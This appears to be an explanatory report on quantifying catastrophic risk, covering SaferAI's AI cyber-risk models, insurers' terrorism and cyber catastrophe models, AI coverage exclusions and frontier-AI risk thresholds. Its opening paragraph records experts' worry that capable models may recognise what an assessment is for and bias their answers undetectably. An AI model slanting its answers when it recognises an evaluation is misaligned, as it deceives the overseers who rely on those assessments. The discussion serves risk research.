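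Circularity is also a problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates and its own Cybench score set the level for the best AI of 2025. Specialists at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that as models become more capable and recognise what an assessment is for, their answers could be biased in ways that are hard to detect. The specialists did not want to rule out simulated experts, since people who know both AI and the relevant field are scarce. They recommended combining simulated experts with human oversight and testing them against real outcomes, which nobody has yet done for this use.

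### Networks, bands and conditional estimates

SaferAI's models calculate in one direction, from a benchmark score to a loss. A fuller Bayesian network can also calculate backwards, from effects to causes. Such a network consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values.

In the earlier example with two kinds of groups, skill is a common cause of success at every step. If investigators see a group complete the first two steps, the probability that it is skilled rises from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 99%, by Bayes' theorem. Its chance of completing the remaining three steps is then about 72%, compared with 12.5% if the steps were independent.

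Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using networks of this kind to calculate the probability that AI-enabled attacks cross a limit at which a developer would have to pause deployment or a regulator would order an audit. Defences are variables in the network, so an analyst can see what strengthening one would change.

Experts have to supply many probabilities for the network. A variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so without extensions the network cannot represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

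*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* contrasts its own step-by-step approach with that of Wisakanto and colleagues, who multiply only three terms:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

They place the result in one of their broad bands and combine it with a severity band in a ten-level matrix. The bands do not remove the uncertainty. If each of the three terms is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. In the ransomware example, the range from $4 million to $31 million would cross a boundary at $10 million. The last term also reduces the whole attack to one number, so two assessors who disagree about it cannot tell which step they disagree about.

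Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) instead starts from a hypothetical test result and estimates how much the risk would change. In one case, he supposes that AI causes a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

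This has a practical advantage over a benchmark, because a trial with volunteers measures almost exactly the quantity in the condition. However, the relative increase depends heavily on the baseline. An increase of ten percentage points means eleven times as many students succeed if 1% could do it without AI, but only one and a half times as many if 20% could. Baselines are also hard to guess, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial showed.

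GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes a similar approach to self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. It divides the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and draws on past cases and a pilot survey. The main obstacle it identifies is obtaining a rare kind of exploit, one that works on widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything and gives the attacker extensive control. A model like this may be useful mainly for deciding what to test, since an AI system's ability to produce such an exploit matters more to this risk than its average score on 40 puzzles.

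### Whether an untested model is worth having

Researchers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. The models are meant to assess the risk before they do. The 22 specialists at the workshop, whose discussions Jackson and colleagues published in September 2026, did not agree on a standard for validating such a model, but they suggested partial checks.

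Varying each input shows how much the result depends on it. In the ransomware example, a 20% error in the damage changes the loss by 20%, while the same error at all five steps changes it about 2.5-fold, so research on the steps would be more useful than research on the damage. Controlled trials can test parts of a model, such as its estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers. The specialists also wanted a record of every assumption and the evidence for it, so that a new AI model or a new kind of attack would prompt a review of the assumptions it affects.

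SaferAI has said it wants to publish predictions before such trials. One of its models already predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data, enough for security companies to notice. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because AI and the attackers' methods change at the same time.

The lack of a reliable baseline also makes it difficult to test the models against past attacks. Estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely, and victims often keep attacks secret. SaferAI's baseline figures come mostly from the two or three years before attackers made much use of AI, and they will be hard to update.

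The specialists were also concerned about correlated parameters. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, yet most models treat the parameters as independent. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45. Estimating these correlations would require more guesses, and a poor guess might add more uncertainty than it removes. This is an argument for models with few parameters, but it conflicts with the reason for dividing the attack into steps.

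The nine scenarios also leave out most of the 560 combinations, and SaferAI makes no allowance for routes to success that its models do not list. The workshop's participants therefore thought many current models give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a defender compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that the risk is below a legal limit. If the estimates for the included scenarios are too high, the result may not be a lower bound.

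When SaferAI posted *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Fabien questioned whether the breakdown improves the estimate. He guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if they were given a description of the AI system and asked to estimate the yearly damage, because they would allow for rising attacks, better defences and government intervention, which the model leaves out. He argued that if the experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, the structure chosen by the organisers hides their disagreement. He added that the nuclear industry relies much more on models.

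SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier. In its experience, experts interpret even narrow questions differently, so those who estimate only the total may have very different attacks in mind. It cited older studies in which breaking a question down led to better estimates, but conceded that their findings may not apply to AI risk. It would like to ask experts both kinds of question and compare the answers, but has not had the time or money.

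Fabien's objection is the stronger argument about the size of the total. In the worked example, dependence between the steps changed the answer more than an error of 0.1 at every step did, and an expert who thinks about the whole attack might allow for that dependence without being asked. But his proposal would leave a decision-maker with a single number and a written explanation. SaferAI's experts disagreed too, and its model shows that this was mostly about the number of attackers and the damage, which better crime statistics could help to settle.

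SaferAI's broader defence draws on the history of the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, after the Lewis panel criticised it. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures on which regulators had concentrated, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events. Because the study's assumptions were in writing, critics could challenge them individually and later studies could improve on them. The assumptions in the ransomware example can be challenged in the same way. A critic who thinks that skilled groups carry out most of the successful attacks can change one assumption and get $118 million instead of $12.5 million, and anyone who disagrees knows which assumption to investigate.

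## How insurers model terrorism and cyber losses

Insurers set prices with calculations similar to SaferAI's estimate of ransomware losses, but they lose money when their results are too low, whereas nobody has to pay if SaferAI's estimate is wrong. Their catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters to estimate how large losses could be and how often they could occur, were first built for hurricanes and earthquakes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, modellers extended them to terrorism, which has no natural frequency, and later to cyber attacks, which have neither a natural frequency nor a physical process to simulate. Insurers are now deciding how to treat AI.

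### From a list of storms to a loss curve

Saleh, in *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future*, divides a catastrophe model into five parts. Saleh works for Moody's, which sells such models.

- The event set is a library of possible disasters, each with a place, a strength and a frequency.
- The hazard part calculates how intense each event would be at each location, such as the wind speed at a particular house.
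- The vulnerability part converts that intensity into damage.
- The exposure part lists the insured property and its value. (Insurers use "exposure" for what they could lose, not for the operating time in a base rate.)
- The financial part applies the terms of the policies, such as the deductible, which the customer bears, and the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses in a coastal town, each worth $300,000. Each policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $150,000 limit. For simplicity, the event set contains only three storms, and each storm damages all the houses equally.

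| Storm | Frequency per year | Damage per house | Insurer pays per house | Insurer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Strong | 0.02 | $60,000 | $55,000 | $55 million |
| Severe | 0.005 | $180,000 | $150,000 | $150 million |

Multiplying each loss by its frequency and adding the results gives an average annual loss of $1.95 million. The insurer must therefore charge at least $1,950 per house before costs and profit.

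The loss exceedance curve shows how often a loss of a given size or larger occurs. It is the F–N curve with money in place of deaths. In this example, the insurer loses $150 million once in 200 years, at least $55 million once in 40 years, and at least $1 million once in 8 years. Real event sets contain tens of thousands of storms, so their curves are smoother.

EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so the industry often quotes the 1-in-200-year loss. The chance of a loss at least that large in any 30-year period is 14%, which is less remote than the name suggests.

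The top of the curve depends on how often the rarest events occur. If the severe storm came once in 400 years instead of 200, the 1-in-200-year loss in the example would fall from $150 million to $55 million. For hurricanes, modellers can use more than a century of records and the physics of how storms form and move.

### Giving terrorism a frequency

The September 2001 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism. By the end of 2002, three modelling companies, AIR, EQECAT and RMS, had built terrorism models.

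Most parts of the catastrophe model carried over to terrorism. The weight of a truck bomb and its distance from a building determine the blast pressure, and engineers know roughly what that pressure does to walls and windows. An insurer can therefore calculate what it would lose if a five-ton bomb exploded outside a particular office tower, and stop selling policies on that street if the loss would be too high. For this, it doesn't need to know how often attacks happen, just as a planner can map the worst ammonia release without knowing how often the tank fails.

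Insurers need an estimate of attack frequency to set a premium. AIR obtained its estimate from a panel of former counterterrorism officials using the Delphi method, which resembles the IDEA protocol and has the same weakness with rare events.

At RMS, which Moody's later bought, Gordon Woo relied more on game theory, the mathematics of opponents who respond to each other. His *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002) treated terrorists as looking for targets that offer a large effect for little resistance, so better protection at one target pushes them towards another.

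Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of $9 billion at a tower or $4.5 billion at a station. The defender divides a fixed number of guards between them, and an attack on either fails with a probability equal to that target's share of the guards. If the tower has two thirds of the guards, the expected loss from an attempted attack is 9 × 1/3 = $3 billion at the tower and 4.5 × 2/3 = $3 billion at the station, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. Any other division would make one target more attractive.

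The attacker must also choose unpredictably, or the defender would move the guards. The defender gains nothing by moving them only if the attacker picks the tower one time in three and the station two times in three. The station is less valuable but more likely to be attacked because it has fewer guards, which is the opposite of what a ranking by value alone would predict.

The equilibrium describes how attempts divide among targets, but not how often terrorists make them. To estimate the number of successful attacks, Woo looked at how plots fail. Each extra conspirator is another person the police might notice or recruit. If each has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others, a plot by three people stays secret 73% of the time and a plot by nineteen, the number of hijackers in 2001, only 14% of the time. Woo also argued that attacks, unlike tank failures, do not follow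 a Poisson process, because governments tighten security after an attack.

These arguments limit the guesswork but don't remove it. Someone still has to judge how many plots begin and how much terrorists value each target. RMS offered its customers several "threat outlooks" with different overall attack frequencies, and the customer's choice among them could affect the premium more than the blast calculation.

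### Probabilities for people who can see the defences

The US Department of Homeland Security faced the same difficulty in its *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* of 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents. The department used a 17-step event tree, from the choice of agent and target to the release. Experts gave a probability for each branch, including those that represented the terrorists' decisions.

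The National Research Council's 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, advised against basing decisions on the assessment's results until the department had corrected the deficiencies. The committee, chaired by Gregory Parnell, found mathematical errors and needless complexity, but its main objection was to how the branches represented terrorists' decisions. Terrorists observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, so the committee wanted models in which they make such choices.

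Treating the probability of attack as fixed can lead to a bad division of guards between the tower and the station. Suppose experts put the probability of an attack on the tower at two thirds, because it is the more valuable target, and the analyst keeps that figure fixed. Moving 1% of the guards to the tower then appears to save $60 million per attempt, while moving 1% to the station appears to save only $15 million. The analyst therefore sends every guard to the tower and calculates an expected loss of 1/3 × $4.5 billion = $1.5 billion. But a terrorist who sees the unguarded station attacks it, and the loss is $4.5 billion, which is three times the calculated figure and 50% more than the $3 billion loss under the best division of guards.

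Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) replied in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that probabilities are a legitimate way for a defender to express uncertainty about an adversary, though they doubted that any single method would be enough. Experts can estimate the probability of each choice the adversary might make given a particular set of defences, and estimate it again when the defences change. In the example, an expert who knew that every guard was at the tower would surely put the probability of an attack on the station close to one. This method works, but experts must answer more questions for each additional defence under consideration.

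Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even perfectly calibrated expert probabilities may mislead defenders, because attackers act on their own information. If experts cannot tell which one of ten attack methods works, they may reasonably give each a probability of 10%. A terrorist who has tested all ten will use the one that works, and a defence spread evenly across the ten will provide too little protection against it.

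*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) offers an alternative model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the best remaining option, and the defender then responds. Chance applies only to events that are uncertain to both sides, such as whether a release works. The paper demonstrates the model with invented data. In a real application, experts would have to estimate what the attackers want and believe instead of estimating attack probabilities.

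The committee's argument is stronger for comparing defences, because a model with fixed probabilities cannot show attackers moving elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues' argument is stronger for pricing insurance over a single year, when defences change little. SaferAI's cyber models also hold defences constant, so a developer who used them to choose safeguards could not see whether attackers would move elsewhere, as in the example of the guarded tower.

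### The American backstop

Few insurers trusted the new models enough to return to the market without government support. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government pay most of the losses from a very large attack. The government charges no premium in advance, so it doesn't need to estimate how often attacks will happen.

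The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million, some or all of which it could later recover through a surcharge on policyholders. Total payments under the programme are capped at $100 billion a year.

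No certified attack has ever triggered the programme, according to Claims Journal's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). It has therefore cost taxpayers almost nothing so far, but its design is also untested. An insurers' trade association, which wants the programme renewed, told Claims Journal that terrorists adapt to defences and that data on attempted attacks is secret.

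The present law expires on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives passed a renewal on 29 June 2026 by 373 votes to 15. The bill would extend the programme to 2034 and raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million from 2029 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own version in late September. Both bills would extend the programme for seven years but set different thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one text (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

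Insurers pressed for early renewal of the federal terrorism insurance program because they were already negotiating policies that run past its expiry at the end of 2027. When the program lapsed for about two weeks at the turn of 2015, some borrowers were technically in default on loans that required terrorism cover, according to BOMA International (2026), a lobby group for building owners.

### Building cyber events from shared suppliers

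A hurricane that hits Florida doesn't damage Tokyo, so an insurer can offset losses in one place with premiums from the other. A flaw in widely used software can stop companies in both places on the same morning. Cyber modellers therefore look at which suppliers companies share, much as hurricane modellers look at which properties are on the same coastline.

CyberCube, which sells cyber models, describes its method in *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum). Each event in its catalogue combines a threat actor, the attacker's methods, a "single point of failure" such as a cloud provider or operating system, and the impact on the companies that depend on it. The modeller then needs to know which policyholders use that supplier, how long they would be unable to work, and what their policies cover.

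Suppose 1,000 of an insurer's customers depend on one cloud provider, and each would lose $200,000 a day without it. Policies for lost business usually cover only losses after a waiting period, here 12 hours. A two-day outage would cost the insurer 1,000 × 1.5 × $200,000 = $300 million, a four-day outage would cost $700 million, and an outage of 12 hours or less would cost nothing. This calculation is as simple as the one for the houses, but no physical law determines how long the outage lasts.

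The number of customers who depend on the provider is uncertain too. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can detect that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but can't easily detect what for. A company that uses Claude to draft emails would barely notice an outage, while one that uses it to handle orders might have to close. Questionnaires can help, but the answers go out of date quickly.

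Modellers estimate the frequency of large events from smaller incidents, what is known about capable attackers, and judgement. They can also publish the loss from a single scenario without giving a frequency. In *Cloud Down* (2018), the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the catastrophe modelling firm AIR estimated that a three- to six-day failure of a leading cloud provider would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

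In *Through the Looking Glass* (2023), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared full loss curves from CyberCube, Guidewire and Moody's RMS models of the worldwide cyber insurance market. Premiums in that market were then about $14 billion a year. The estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from roughly $16 billion to $33 billion, so even the lowest exceeded a year's premiums.

The twofold spread is in the size of the loss, so it is not directly comparable with the wider spread in the ammonia teams' frequencies. The modellers may disagree more about frequency, such as how often a $20 billion loss occurs, just as the ammonia teams disagreed more about frequencies than about distances. The modellers also study the same few incidents and sell to the same customers, so they may share mistakes.

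### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program, NotPetya, through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

Three weeks later, Lloyd's and the modelling company Cyence published *Counting the Cost*, which they had prepared before the attack. One of its scenarios was a mass attack through a flaw in a widely used operating system. They estimated an average total loss of $9.7 billion for a "large" event of this kind, with $762 million insured. They estimated $28.7 billion for an "extreme" event, with $2.1 billion insured.

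The estimated total loss for the large event was almost exactly right, though partly by luck, because NotPetya differed from the scenario in its details. The estimated insured loss was far too low. Property Claim Services, which compiles loss figures for the industry, later put NotPetya's insured loss at more than $3 billion, above even the estimate for the extreme case. About nine tenths of it came from policies that were not written for cyber attacks, mainly property insurance. Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under property policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but the New Jersey courts disagreed, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

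The financial part of the estimate failed, although it should have been the easiest because insurers write the contracts themselves. They responded by excluding cyber attacks from property policies and selling separate cyber cover. From 2023, Lloyd's also required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. These changes made the models more accurate by removing some of the losses they had to predict.

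The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 involved no attacker. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Modellers estimated the insured loss within days:

| Source | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $0.3 billion to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
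| Parametrix (America's 500 largest companies only, without Microsoft) | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |

The ranges overlap, which is reassuring about the exposure data and the financial terms. But the modellers already knew what had failed and for how long, so the outage did not test their event sets or the frequencies assigned to them. Waiting periods probably kept the losses down, as in the 12-hour example.

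Neither incident's losses came near the $16 billion to $33 billion range, so they can't be used to check the top of the curve. By the 3/n rule, even twenty years without a loss that large would show only that one happens less often than about once in seven years.

### AI losses in ordinary policies

Insurers face the same problem with AI that they faced with NotPetya. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) uses "silent AI" for AI risks that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Older policies can cover these risks because they describe the harm and not its cause. If a hospital's AI transcription tool records the wrong dose and a patient dies, the hospital's malpractice policy should cover the claim unless it has an exclusion, as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), from the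 law firm Jones Day, adds that product liability cover may pay for a self-driving car's accident, employment cover for a discriminatory hiring tool, and directors' insurance for a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about AI.

It is not always clear which policy covers a loss. In 2024, fraudsters impersonated executives of the engineering firm Arup in a video call and persuaded an employee to transfer about $25 million. Rosanes points out that such a loss could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover, and the parties might dispute whether the employee paid voluntarily.

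Many insurers are now removing this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, a category that includes some defamation claims. Another leaves cover for physical harm in place. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

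These exclusions may be weaker than their wording suggests. Courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, and policyholders could argue that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is ambiguous. Instead of excluding AI claims entirely, some insurers set a lower limit for them or use a separate endorsement, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

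Businesses seem slow to notice AI exclusions in their insurance. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked theirs. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), makes the same claim and adds that most companies have not bought AI policies. Her company plans to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk.

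Dedicated AI cover exists but is narrow. Munich Re insures against AI models that perform worse than promised. Lloyd's introduced a product in 2025 for losses from AI "hallucinations", or invented facts, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Other insurers, such as CFC, have amended their professional and cyber policies to cover AI expressly. These policies cover faults in one customer's system, which an underwriter can inspect and test.

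### A hundred million and a hundred billion dollars

The most prominent estimate of the hidden exposure comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). In July 2026 the company published *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long study with contributors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

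Trout and colleagues, citing another source, state that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026, where nobody had priced it. They also say that many portfolio managers do not know their AI exposure because they have no data on it, which makes it hard to see how anyone could have measured the share. The figure is best read as a guess that dedicated cover is still very small. According to PYMNTS, some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

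The study's other main figure is about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe, which Rosanes describes as a scenario, not a forecast. Trout and colleagues use it to ask what would follow if insurers suddenly withdrew, as they did after 2001, and suggest that the resulting economic slowdown could cost several trillion dollars. They give no event set or frequency to place the $100 billion on a loss curve, so it cannot be compared with a 1-in-200-year cyber loss.

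Their argument that losses will be correlated is more convincing. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defective model could produce claims from thousands of customers. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, a co-author, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to AI Central. He was worried about a failure that hits many companies at once.

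The insurer Allianz Commercial examined actual claims in its November 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*. IT-Online reports that the claims Allianz is already tracking include car accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems, and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Together these cases could cost the industry around $100 million. AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses.

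That is a thousandth of AIUC's scenario, but the two figures do not conflict, because the first covers known claims and the second a hypothetical disaster. Neither comes with a frequency. Allianz calls the known claims the tip of the iceberg, partly because it expects losses to lag behind the spread of the technology. It also sells insurance to the companies it is warning. Allianz's lawsuit counts are firmer evidence of growth. It counted 22 shareholder lawsuits in the United States by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 7 in 2023.

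Allianz sorts losses by the part AI played. AI may cause the harm directly, contribute to a wider business failure, help a criminal, or make an unrelated interruption worse because the company can no longer work without it. CyberCube has started building an event set with six families of AI events, ranging from copyright disputes over training data to failures of a shared model provider. It places the July break-in at Hugging Face under bad decisions by autonomous systems. The families organise the possible events but do not include their frequencies. Laux and colleagues point out that an AI system can also do harm while working exactly as designed, with no attacker and no fault.

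Trout and colleagues accept that claims records will always lag behind systems that change every few months. They propose that underwriters use performance test scores in place of claims data and adjust the price for safeguards, sector and shared suppliers. An underwriter could learn from such tests which of two AI customer-service agents is more likely to invent a refund policy. Converting a score into a number of claims would need the kind of judgement that SaferAI obtained from its experts.

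### Why insurers can sell cover on weak models

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies against AI errors, with a limit of $1 million each and a premium of $20,000. Its model predicts that 1% of them will claim the full limit in a year, so it expects to collect $20 million and pay $10 million. If the true rate is 3%, it will pay about $30 million and lose $10 million. It can then triple the price or leave the market at the next renewal. The insurer will see the error in its accounts within a year or two, whereas a threefold error in a chemical plant's safety case might go unnoticed for decades.

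Yearly repricing helps only with losses frequent enough to appear in the claims data. For rare losses, the insurer depends on the policy limit. If every customer claims in the same year, it pays at most $1 billion, whatever the cause. The limit caps the insurer's worst case as the 100 tonnes in the tank capped the planner's, except that the insurer can choose the limit. The insurer can also cap total payment for claims from one model provider's failure at $30 million, or exclude such failures until somebody can model them, as Trout and colleagues recommend.

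Policy limits protect insurers less when AI losses fall under silent cover, meaning policies written without AI in mind. An insurer may have sold the same company property, cyber, professional and directors' cover, each with its own limit, and a single AI failure could lead to claims under all of them. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports an expectation that a few large AI losses will fall on existing products first, much as losses from NotPetya did.

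Insurers can sell on the risks they do not want to keep. Reinsurers take a share of the losses above a chosen amount and spread it over many insurers and many kinds of disaster. Since 2023, investors have also bought cyber catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a large enough attack occurs. None of these parties needs an accurate model, provided each can bear being wrong about a small part of the total.

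These arrangements limit the insurer's loss but do not reduce the harm. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cope, under strain, with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, like those in the nuclear industry, and a government backstop above it. TRIA in its current form would not work as that backstop, because it covers only acts that people commit to coerce the public or the government. It would not cover a faulty model update or, it seems, an attack that an AI agent carried out without being told to.

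A government that covered this top layer of losses could do so without charging a premium, as the US government does for terrorism. It would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe, and it could not leave the market after a bad year.

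## Risk limits when the risk cannot be calculated

In many industries, governments set numerical limits on risk, and regulators compare the calculated risk of a plant or an aircraft with the limit. Forecasts of the yearly risk from AI-assisted attacks can differ by a factor of 200 or more, so the result of such a comparison for AI would depend mostly on which forecaster the regulator asked. AI developers and lawmakers have therefore turned to other kinds of limit.

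### What the limits do elsewhere

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published its framework for tolerable risk in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extends it to workplace hazards in general. The framework divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Risks in the middle region are tolerable if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE usually asks for no further action.

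| Limit | Level | What the analyst must calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 a year | One person's yearly chance of being killed |
| Public, unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 a year | The same, for someone living nearby |
| Both, broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million a year | The same |
| Accident killing 50 or more | More than once in 5,000 years | The frequency-fatality curve |
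| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | About 1 in a billion flight hours | The frequency of each combination of failures |

The ammonia calculation gave results in the same units as the risk limits. The risk from one tank to the house 450 m away was 1 in 10 million a year. If all ten pressurised tanks contributed equally, the total would be 1 in a million a year, which is the boundary of the broadly acceptable region.

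HSE says its individual risk limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better than the limits require. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 farming, forestry and fishing workers died at work, as did about 1 in 21,000 construction workers. HSE describes its limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

The group limit comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable once the operators had made improvements, and HSE turned that judgement into a number. HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extended the number into a line on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The line allows an accident killing 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. At that frequency, the most pessimistic of the ASSURANCE teams estimated that an accident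 at the ammonia store would kill 2,000 people, and the others estimated between 20 and 200. The store would therefore be intolerable by the most pessimistic team's estimate but tolerable by the others.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, applies its limit to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is for all system failures together to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each may therefore happen at most once in a billion hours.

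Testing an aircraft for billions of hours is impossible, so manufacturers calculate the frequency from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* restricts this calculation in three ways:

- Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as one failure.
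- No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for example when the physics of the failure is too implausible.
- A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are uncertain.

The FAA's definition of external events also leaves out sabotage, so the manufacturer does not have to estimate how often people will try to bring the aircraft down. A limit on the risk of AI misuse would require an estimate of how often people will try to misuse the AI.

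### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed risk thresholds for the most capable AI systems. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may become. Under one such threshold, for example, an AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.

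If such thresholds use the same unit for every danger, like expected deaths, they can keep a developer from spending heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one. The developer also has to commit to them in advance, so it cannot look at an estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. The thresholds leave developers free to choose the cheapest safeguards that work.

A developer could compare its risk estimate with the threshold before each release, as a chemical company does. Koessler and colleagues call this direct use. Indirect use means working out beforehand which test results would indicate that the risk is over the threshold, and then acting on the results.

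Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a trial showed a fivefold uplift for beginners. That increase is four times the allowance, so the developer would have to add safeguards before uplift reached that level. But a quarter of the forecasters put the total risk at 0.005% or less. If they are right, AI could multiply the risk twentyfold and stay within the allowance.

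Koessler and colleagues themselves consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases. A risk threshold also gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate, which the uncertainty makes easy to defend. They suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the total. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

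A weak risk estimate is still weak when it is used indirectly, to help set a capability threshold. But the argument then takes place when no finished product is waiting for release, and outsiders can examine one published threshold more easily than a new estimate for every model.

The regulator would also have to decide which dangers the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The launch regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI threshold would need a similar list of dangers, and nobody has a complete one.

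Cyber attacks happen even without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would count only the risk that AI adds. That amount depends on the baseline. If a developer may include its competitors' expected models in the baseline, its own model appears to add little. If every developer reasoned this way, the total risk would keep rising.

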